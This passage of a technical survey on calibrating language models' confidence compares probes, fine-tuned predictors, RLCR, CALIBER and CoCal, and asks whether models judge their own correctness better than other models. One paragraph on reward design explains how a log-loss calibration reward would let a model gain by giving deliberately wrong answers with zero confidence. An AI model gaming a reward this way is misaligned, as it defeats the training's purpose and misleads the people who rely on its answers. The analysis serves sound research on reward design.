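A trained predictor, like an assessor, might have learned only which topics the model gets wrong. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong answer options but kept the original marks. The marks then gave no information about the answers shown, so only the questions could help to predict them.

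The predictor trained this way did about as well as a probe, but significantly worse than one trained on the real answers. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model something about whether an answer fits its question, on top of which questions are hard. The result is less flattering to the probe. Classifiers on ordinary sentence embeddings, which come from a separate model, also matched it on open answers, so the frozen activations may have added little that the text didn't already reveal. (A fine-tuned Mistral could even judge Llama's answers better than Llama could, which bears on the dispute about self-knowledge.)

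### When the subject or format changes

The training data contained almost no social science, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on the rest. A change of format was harder, mainly from multiple choice to open answers; predictors trained on open answers did well on multiple choice. A probe trained on multiple choice failed on open answers, while LoRA + Prompt with the same training beat even a probe trained on open answers. Fine-tuning also lowered confidence on questions with no known answer, although the training had used only answerable ones.

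The programming test differed most from the 16 datasets, none of which contained code. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy problems, and Kapoor and colleagues compared LoRA + Prompt with asking the untrained model the same kind of question.

| Target model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained → trained | ECE, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.66 → 0.85 | 0.70 → 0.21 |
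| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.47 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.57 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.46 |

Training improved the ranking of programs for all three models but improved calibration for only one. The Llama figure is weak evidence because the model solved only two of 62 problems (3.2%). For the other two models, the predictor learned something useful for ranking programs, but Mistral 7B Instruct's confidence values were still off by more than half the scale on average.

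### Rewarding accurate confidence

Probes and adapters are used to assess answers the model has already learned to give, whereas reinforcement learning can change how the model answers and the confidence it reports at the same time. The usual method for reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each question, a program grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so reporting doubt does not increase the reward.

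Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is the mark and $q$ the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, as in ConfidenceBench, so the expected reward is

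$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The best report is again the true probability $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if it can choose between answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, reporting those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Reporting 0.9 for the better answer lowers its expected reward to 0.27.

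The correctness term is essential. With the squared penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right earns $-p(1-p)$ on average. That is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right but 0 for one that is certainly wrong, so the model could avoid all penalties by giving nonsense with a confidence of zero.

The kind of penalty also matters. Logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training classifiers, likewise makes $p$ the best report, but the expected reward is then

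$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p=0.5$ this reward is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while at $p=0$ it is 0. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence therefore earns more than an honest attempt with an even chance of success, or with any chance below about 65%. A larger bonus for correctness only moves the problem to harder questions. If a right answer earns 2, the reward at $p=0.5$ becomes positive, but at $p=0.1$ it is 0.2 − 0.325 = −0.125. No finite bonus removes the problem, because the logarithmic penalty is unbounded. Damani and colleagues prove that if the penalty is bounded, a large enough bonus always removes the problem, and for the squared error a bonus of 1 is just enough.

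The proof doesn't cover how strongly the reward favors better answers. The expected reward, $p^2$, is almost flat near zero, so raising the chance of success on a hard question from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, compared with 0.10 under RLVR. The reward still favors the better answer, but more weakly on the questions where the model has most to learn.

### How well does RLCR work?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't reliably answer some of the questions. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. For comparison, they trained a model with ordinary RLVR and fitted two predictors to its answers: a linear probe, and a second language model of the same size fine-tuned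 as a classifier. They also tested every method on six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR model's stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the RLVR model | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
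| RLCR model's stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's accuracy was 62.1% on HotpotQA and 56.2% on the other datasets, compared with 63.0% and 53.9% for RLVR. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still high, and on unfamiliar datasets the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

When training used mathematics problems instead, RLCR lost its lead on familiar questions, where the separate classifier had the same ECE (0.10) and a much better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On other tasks RLCR was again slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.57 for the better of two classifiers. These classifiers differed only in their loss function, but that changed ECE on other tasks by 0.06 after mathematics training and by 0.09, in the opposite direction, after HotpotQA training. RLCR's ECE lead over the better classifier was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.03, so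 its advantage in ranking answers is more convincing.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

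RLCR trains a model to state its confidence once, after answering. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state it both before reasoning and after answering. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its estimate should match its success rate on that question. Afterwards it also has its reasoning and answer, so its estimate should match whether that answer is right. During training the model makes 32 attempts at each question. If 20 succeed, the target for the early estimate is 0.625 in all 32 attempts, while the target for the late estimate is 1 for each successful attempt and 0 for the other 12. The model receives a reward for each estimate based on its squared error, and a separate reward for a right answer.

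The early estimate has to be trained first. Its target is the same for every attempt at a question, so its reward varies little between attempts, and the algorithm learns only from that variation. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the early estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and retrained simplified versions of earlier methods under the same conditions. The table gives ECE first and AUROC second, and CALIBER's results use its late estimate. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA of questions about obscure facts.

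| Tested on | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

CALIBER's ECE was lower than RLCR's in every case. The mathematics figures are somewhat optimistic for all the methods because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which training checkpoint to report. On SimpleQA the models were right only about 5% of the time, so even CALIBER's confidence was far too high. Another method, which states confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics with the larger model, but its AUROC was 0.508, so it had learned little more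 than the model's average accuracy.

The researchers swapped the two targets to test whether the match between estimate and target matters. Outside mathematics, the swap raised ECE in all six comparisons, for example from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA with the larger model. AUROC changed much less (0.857 to 0.840) and sometimes improved. A rival method trains its late confidence only on the success rate for the question, not on which individual attempts failed, yet it ranked TriviaQA answers better than CALIBER at both model sizes. Much of what these models learn to express seems to be how hard the question is for them, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' result with the wrong answers.

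Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER works better on new tasks because the model first explicitly estimates whether it can answer the question. The larger model's early estimates don't support this. On SimpleQA they averaged 0.878 when the answer was right and 0.876 when it was wrong, and on mathematics 0.936 and 0.912. They were close to constant, and nearly all the useful information appeared after the reasoning. The smaller model's early estimates were more informative, averaging 0.785 on mathematics when the answer was right and 0.626 when it was wrong.

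### A separate companion

RLCR and CALIBER use the same weights for answering and for judging, so learning one can interfere with learning the other. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) use separate weights for each. Their method, CoCal, runs ordinary RLVR and saves the activations and mark of every answer the model writes during training. A small network, the companion, then learns to predict the marks from the activations. Its input is the last token's activations and the average activations over the whole answer, a total of 8,192 numbers for Qwen3-8B.

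The companion is a probe. A probe is normally trained on the finished model's answers, but this one is also trained on mistakes that the model made earlier in training and no longer makes. To test whether this helps, Ni and colleagues trained an identical probe on the same number of fresh answers from the finished model. They trained on mathematics and tested on five sets of competition and school problems and five sets of factual questions. DCPO, another reinforcement learning method, applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

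| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| Probe trained afterwards | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.876 | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |

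CoCal's advantage over the ordinary probe was small on mathematics and large on factual questions. Ni and colleagues point out that the record of the whole training run contains more errors, which may reduce overconfidence, but this can't fully explain the advantage. On SQuAD, the two probes had almost the same average confidence (0.352 for CoCal and 0.344 for the ordinary probe), close to the accuracy of 0.317. Yet their ECEs were 0.037 and 0.143, because the ordinary probe's confidence was too high on some answers and too low on others. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of old mistakes, because CoCal's training data was in chronological order and the ordinary probe's was shuffled.

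The method in the last row, counting how many of ten sampled answers agree, requires no graded answers, yet it ranked answers best on both kinds of question. Training mainly improved the confidence values and saved time. CoCal takes 0.2 milliseconds per answer once the model has written it, while sampling ten answers takes nearly nine times as long as sampling one.

The CoCal figures in the table come from a version trained on a modified target, in which a wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets the share of the model's eight attempts that were right. On a question that the model solves half the time, these targets average 0.25 rather than 0.5, so this version leans toward low confidence. The version trained on plain right-or-wrong marks did better on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896. Ni and colleagues also trained a companion that, like an assessor, reads only the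 question. Its AUROC was 0.785 on mathematics and 0.650 on facts, but it gave its estimate in under 45 milliseconds, before the model has to answer.

### What does the training cost?

A probe doesn't change the target model's answers, and neither does an adapter that is switched on only for judging. Reinforcement learning for confidence can make the answers worse, but the size of the loss varies across experiments. In tests by Damani and colleagues, RLCR lost 0.9 points of accuracy on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. In tests by Finlay and colleagues, it lost 0.3 and 0.7 points on mathematics. Ni and colleagues found an average loss of 9.9 points.

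The choice of test questions explains part of the gap. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, RLCR lost only 0.4 points on MATH500, a broad set of 500 problems, but 22 points on one high-school contest and 15 on a harder one. Four small contests, with 145 problems in total, make up four fifths of the average. Finlay and colleagues also found a loss outside mathematics. Their larger model scored 42.8% on GPQA after RLCR and 59.9% after RLVR, though their smaller model lost nothing there. The loss seems to be small on ordinary questions and occasionally large on hard or unfamiliar ones. The weak incentive near $p=0$ may contribute, but nobody has tested that.

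| Method | Access needed | Graded answers used | Accuracy compared with the same model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | About 20,000 | Unchanged |
| LoRA + Prompt | Weights | About 20,000; 1,000 did nearly as well | Unchanged |
| RLCR | Weights and a reinforcement learning run | 640,000 on HotpotQA (20,000 questions, 32 answers each) | 0.2 to 9.9 points lower |
| CALIBER | Weights and a reinforcement learning run | 32 per question over 500 training steps | 0.9 to 1.6 points lower on mathematics |
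| CoCal | Activations and the record of a reinforcement learning run | About 246,000 | Unchanged |

Grades for reinforcement learning are easy to get where a program can check the answer, which is why all three methods learned from mathematics or from questions with short reference answers. In law or medicine, an expert may have to mark every answer, so it is feasible to collect the 1,000 examples that Kapoor and colleagues needed, but not hundreds of thousands. CoCal adds only 15 seconds of training if the developer has kept the record of the run. Without that record, collecting the same number of new answers took 14 hours on one graphics processor.

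Customers who reach a model only through a text interface can't use any of these methods on it directly. They benefit from RLCR or CALIBER only if the developer applies it, in which case the confidence appears in the reply. CoCal's confidence stays in the companion, so the developer would have to publish it separately, and the model's own statements about its confidence would not become more accurate.

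## Does a model judge its own answers better than another model can?

Most of the predictors described so far use the target model's token probabilities, repeated answers or activations. Their success suggests that a model may have private information about its own correctness, such as an internal sign of whether it recalled a fact or put together a plausible answer. The opposing view is that a predictor needs only enough knowledge of the subject to judge the answer and a record of the target model's past mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues compare this record to a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each language she speaks. Someone who can recognize a language by its sound can use the spreadsheet to estimate how likely she is to make a mistake, even without understanding what she says.

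A model could judge its own answers fairly well under either view, so good self-assessment doesn't show which view is right. A better test is to have two models each predict which questions both of them will answer correctly. If private information matters, each model should have an advantage in predicting its own results.

### Swapping the predictors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test on MMLU in *Generalized Correctness Models*. The target models wrote free-form answers averaging 198 tokens, and another model graded them against the reference answers. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded answers to judge correctness with P(True), much as in LoRA + Prompt. In a second version, the predictor receives only the question and the name of the model that will answer it.

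| Target model | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Itself | 0.730 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 0.728 | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

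Calibration was good in all sixteen cases, with an ECE between 0.016 and 0.029. The largest difference in the table is that Qwen2.5-72B was much better than Llama 3 70B at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. They introduced the question-only version to remove that advantage, because the predictor doesn't see the answer and so can't check it.

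To separate self-knowledge from general strength, we can compare the average of the two self-predictions in each pair with the average of the two cross-predictions, so that each model counts once as predictor and once as target in both averages. When the predictor sees only the question, self-prediction has a higher AUROC by 0.009 for the smaller pair and 0.013 for the larger. The same calculation on the swap by Kadavath and colleagues also gives 0.013. With about 3,500 test questions, a single AUROC varies by about 0.01 by chance, so these differences may reflect a very small real effect or none.

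When the answer is shown, self-prediction is worse than prediction by another model, by 0.014 and 0.017. This is probably because a model tends to approve its own mistakes, as Tan and colleagues found with P(True), while another model often has different misconceptions.

Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy, meaning the share of answers that a predictor correctly classifies as right or wrong. When predictors saw only the question, accuracy was 77.6% for Llama 3 70B predicting itself and 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B predicting Llama. But always predicting success would have scored about 78%, so these two accuracies are little evidence about self-knowledge, and AUROC is more informative here.

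Fine-tuning might hide or overwrite a model's private signals. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters judge themselves and each other without training. AUROC averaged 0.685 for self-prediction and 0.694 for cross-prediction, and Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five targets. A separate comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also without training, favoured self-prediction by about 0.03, so the result varies somewhat with the setup.

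The predictor's strength matters far more than whether it is judging its own answers. Gemma 3 models of three sizes judged answers from the smallest, which has 4 billion parameters. That model judged its own answers correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the 12-billion-parameter model and 83.1% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

This fits the earlier result by Kapoor and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 did. They present this as a disagreement with Kadavath and colleagues, who, in their reading, link good confidence estimates to self-knowledge. Because Mistral is the stronger model, the result rules out a large advantage for a model judging its own answers, but not a small one. A strong open model can therefore provide confidence estimates for a closed model, as long as somebody has graded a sample of the closed model's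 answers.

### One predictor for eight models

If a model has no special advantage in judging its own answers, a single predictor can learn from the graded answers of many models and be used for all of them. Xiao and colleagues trained such a predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models: Qwen2.5 in four sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B itself, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B into eight specialist predictors, each trained on the graded answers of one target model. None of the predictors was trained on the test questions.

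The general predictor had a higher AUROC than the specialist for every target model on MMLU, and also on TriviaQA when it was trained on that dataset. The average was 0.866 against 0.825 on MMLU and 0.901 against 0.869 on TriviaQA. ECE was about 0.024 for both kinds of predictor. A general predictor trained on six models' attempts at Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, also outperformed the specialists. Its AUROC was 0.891 against 0.838 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.929 against 0.901 for Llama 3.1 8B.

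Part of this advantage comes from longer training. Each of the eight specialists received only an eighth as much training as the general predictor. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they began to overfit, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU was 0.894 for the specialist and 0.912 for the general predictor. This narrowed the gap from 0.033 to 0.018 and brought the specialist slightly above the 0.890 that the general predictor had reached with ordinary training.

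The next table compares the general predictor with the target models' own judgments on MMLU. Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B were absent from its training data.

| Target model | Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Its own P(True), untrained | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself, trained on its record | 0.029 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Specialist | 0.029 | 0.803 |
| Llama 3 70B | General predictor | 0.025 | 0.849 |
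| Phi-3-mini | Its own P(True), untrained | 0.042 | 0.643 |
| Phi-3-mini | Specialist | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| Phi-3-mini | General predictor | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own P(True), untrained | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-32B | Specialist | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | General predictor | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The drop in ECE from 0.200 to 0.025 for Llama 3 70B compares an untrained predictor with a trained one, so the second and third rows are a fairer test of self-knowledge. When both were trained on the same record, a model with 8 billion parameters judged Llama 3 70B's answers slightly better than Llama 3 70B did. Qwen3-32B, without training, ranked its own answers almost as well as either trained predictor did. For a strong reasoning model, training on a record may mostly correct the level of confidence.

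In selective answering with a 5% error tolerance, the general predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own P(True) and 10.8% more than the specialist.

Transferring the predictor to a new dataset was harder than transferring it to a new model. Xiao and colleagues applied the predictor trained on MMLU to Llama 3.1 8B's answers on TriviaQA. It ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031. Both datasets mostly test factual knowledge, so this was a fairly modest change of task.

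Training on both datasets at once raised AUROC slightly on each, for example from 0.881 to 0.892 for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. But it worsened ECE from 0.029 to 0.046 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

The low calibration errors also depend on batch size, the number of training examples processed before each update. For a specialist predicting the correctness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, ECE was 0.025 with batches of 16, but 0.146 with batches of one and 0.102 with batches of 128. Batches of one gave the highest accuracy (81.0%), so choosing a predictor by accuracy alone could select a badly calibrated one.

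### What does the general predictor rely on?

Xiao and colleagues retrained the predictors with different parts of the input removed. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B, tested on MMLU. In the middle version, the predictor received only the letter of the option that the target model chose, not the rest of its reply.

| The predictor sees | Specialist's AUROC | General predictor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
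| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full reply | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone provides most of the information. The general predictor benefits here because models get similar questions wrong. In ten MMLU subjects, the eight models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than five percentage points.

Adding the letter lets the predictor use its own knowledge to judge the answer. This raised accuracy by 7 points for the general predictor and by 4 for the specialist, so training on many models' answers seems to improve this skill in particular.

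Xiao and colleagues interpret the last step, from the letter to the full reply, as the value of phrasing, such as the difference between "4" and "I believe the answer is 4". This interpretation is probably too narrow, because the full reply often includes the model's reasoning, especially in mathematics, so the predictor can also find errors in the argument.

They then removed the target model's name from the version with the letter only, because the predictor might recognize the model from the style of a full reply. The general predictor's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the specialist's 0.810.

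This weakens the claim that predictions are accurate because the predictor was trained on a record of the particular model's answers. The general predictor has learned which questions are hard for language models and how to recognize a wrong answer, and giving it the model's name adds little. The graded record is useful mainly for training a good judge. Xiao and colleagues expect the name to matter more when the predictor can't assess the answer itself. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

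### Looking up similar past cases

A predictor can also use a record of graded answers without training on it. Xiao and colleagues stored each graded answer with an embedding of the question and reply. For every new answer, they retrieved the five most similar past cases and put them in the prompt with their grades. A language model then output its confidence as a percentage. The table shows AUROC without and with the retrieved cases.

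| Predictor | Target model | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.833 → 0.862 | 0.856 → 0.877 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.725 → 0.796 | 0.747 → 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.805 → 0.785 | 0.821 → 0.855 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.738 → 0.726 | 0.687 → 0.755 |

Retrieval helped the larger predictor in every case. For Gemma 3 27B on MMLU, it also raised accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. Xiao and colleagues report no gains for Qwen3-8B and suggest that a predictor needs some basic ability to benefit. That fits the MMLU results, but on TriviaQA the small model's AUROC improved more than the large model's.

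The marks may not be the only cause of the improvement. A similar past question can also supply a fact that helps judge the new answer. A test with the marks hidden would show how much the marks contribute. Retrieval still left the confidence values poorly calibrated, with an ECE of at least 0.103 in every case. It is also slow, taking about 2.6 seconds per answer with Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.125 seconds for the trained general predictor. But one can add new graded answers at any time without retraining.

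### Is there any private knowledge at all?

The swap experiments may miss a private signal because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose Llama's activations contain a signal that Llama will answer correctly. If Qwen usually gets the same questions right, that signal can predict Qwen's success almost as well as one from Qwen's own activations.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Masked by Consensus*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. For each target model, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the activations of the other models and of an embedding model. Each probe used activations from the question alone to predict whether the target model would answer correctly.

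On the full test sets, a model's own activations were not reliably better than another model's at predicting whether its answers were correct. The only exception was Gemma on factual questions, where its own activations were better by about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so they probably represent the questions better in general. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions.

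Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. In mathematics they gave no advantage. The factual advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later layers, which is consistent with it reflecting whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory. Whether a model can solve a mathematics problem seems to depend more on the problem itself, which is available to any model.

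A model's private signal about whether its own answers are correct is real but weak. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B to the comparison, the advantage of the target model's own probe on disputed factual questions ranged from zero to 0.034. The percentages they report imply that the best outside probes had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these questions, and the target model's own probe at most about 0.57, so both performed close to chance.

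The selection of questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. When only one of the two models succeeds on a question, any sign in Llama's activations that Llama will succeed implies that the other model will fail. The gap is good evidence that activations contain information specific to each model, but it overstates what a user would gain. That gain was roughly zero on the full test sets, which are a better guide to practical benefit.

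Other evidence for introspection concerns behaviour instead of correctness. According to Ashuach and colleagues, *Looking Inward* (Felix Binder and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models did. The advantage was often limited to simple settings and didn't consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks.

Even a strong result of this kind would not show whether a model judges its own answers better than another model can, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model. A model may predict perfectly that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without any sign that the answer is wrong. Ashuach and colleagues also cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves incorrect knowledge as when it is right. Private information about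 retrieval would not help a model detect such errors.

The experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Ashuach and colleagues used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, mostly on questions with short, known answers. The plain-language summary of *Generalized Correctness Models* accordingly limits its claim that models judge their own answers no better than other models do to "several settings we test". The practical case for using an outside predictor may be weaker for the strongest models of 2026. The best outside predictors in these experiments usually had more knowledge than the target model, and the developer of a leading model can't easily find a predictor with more knowledge than that model.

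### Does a record go stale?

A record of graded answers describes the model that gave them, and developers keep changing their models. If a predictor's accuracy comes mostly from that record and little from the model's private information, the predictor could become outdated without any obvious sign.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, studied this with versions of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned the models' confidence using graded answers from early versions and tested it on later versions. Their main test covers only questions that one later version gets right and another gets wrong. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, each pair of versions differed on 11% to 16% of the questions.

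Exactly one of the two answers to each such question is right, so Wang and colleagues rescale the two confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$ to take this into account:

$$p_1'=\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

For example, confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.73 and 0.27. A predictor that gives both versions the same confidence gets 0.5 for each, and therefore an AUROC of 0.5. A predictor can't do better by judging only the question's difficulty, because both versions have the same question.

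In the table, the first AUROC in each cell is for all TriviaQA questions, and the second is for the questions where the versions differ. Output consistency is the total probability of the model's most likely answer across different wordings.

| Source of confidence | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an earlier version | 0.839 / 0.500 | 0.830 / 0.500 | 0.832 / 0.500 |
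| Trained on earlier versions | 0.880 / 0.748 | 0.834 / 0.806 | 0.860 / 0.688 |
| Output consistency | 0.884 / 0.733 | 0.897 / 0.823 | 0.903 / 0.808 |
| Trained on the versions tested | 0.890 / 0.795 | 0.901 / 0.840 | 0.898 / 0.827 |
| Always prefers the newer version | 0.530 / 0.627 | 0.547 / 0.783 | 0.548 / 0.712 |

In the first row, reusing the old version's confidence gives an AUROC above 0.8 on the full set, because most questions that were easy are still easy. But the old confidence is useless for the questions where the model has changed, so someone who looked only at the full-set score could easily miss that the record is stale.

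Training on earlier versions works better than copying, but the results vary by model. For Olmo 3 7B, it did nearly as well on the full set as training on the current versions, and calibration was equally good. For Marin 8B, calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.083 using the old record and 0.028 using a new one. Marin's 0.806 on changed questions is only slightly above the 0.783 from always trusting the newer version, shown in the last row. If gains and losses of knowledge count equally, the predictor trained on earlier versions preferred the right answer only about 61% of the time.

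In another swap, Wang and colleagues had an earlier version judge the later versions' answers. If the newer version has private access to what it has learned since, it should judge these answers better than its predecessor. On the changed questions, it had a higher AUROC in only three of six combinations of model and dataset. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy quiz questions, the earlier version had a clearly higher AUROC (0.843 against 0.759).

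Output consistency was more reliable, beating the corresponding judgment by an earlier version in five of the six cases. This is a reason to keep using the target model's own signals even if fine-tuned self-assessment has no special advantage. When the model changes, its new answers reflect the change immediately, whereas a record has to be collected again.

A predictor trained on several earlier versions of a model can be more accurate on a later version than one trained on a single earlier version. For Marin 8B, training on one earlier version gave an AUROC of 0.783 on the full set and 0.642 on changed questions, while training on three gave 0.834 and 0.806. For Olmo 3 7B, training on more versions made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a predictor trained on a single version may rely on features specific to that version.

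Predictors transfer better from an early version of a model to the finished one than the reverse. A predictor trained on Olmo 3 7B after 10% of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of a predictor trained on the finished model itself. A predictor trained on the finished model had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the early version. Features that exist early in training probably tend to persist, whereas the finished model has developed others that the early version lacks.

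A predictor may not transfer well even in the favourable direction. Wang and colleagues trained a predictor on true marks for one version of a model and random marks for the next. Its performance generally collapsed on the second version, with no loss on the first. A predictor can therefore do very well on the current version and fail on the next, with no sign of the problem in the current results.

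They also tested the general predictor that Xiao and colleagues had trained on TriviaQA. It received the question and answer but no model name, so it had to judge the answer rather than rely on what it remembered about a particular model. On Olmo 3 7B's changed questions, it did as well as a predictor trained on the current versions (0.808 against 0.795), even though it had not been trained on any of Olmo's answers. However, its ECE on the full set was 0.181 before recalibration and 0.035 after.

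The general predictor fell behind on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, where its base model, Qwen3-8B, more often lacked the knowledge to answer the changed questions. An outside predictor whose strength is its knowledge can therefore go out of date as the target model learns things that the predictor lacks.

The experiments used successive versions of base models in ordinary pretraining. A commercial update can also change the post-training, the answer style or the whole model, and the experiments don't show how useful an old record would be after such changes. The safest course after an update is to grade a fresh sample and compare the predictor's errors on questions where the old and new versions differ, since the average error over all questions may hardly change.

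## What happens when a predictor meets a new task?

A record of graded answers can mislead when either the target model or the questions change. A predictor can fail on a new task for three reasons, which affect calibration and discrimination differently.

### Three ways to fail

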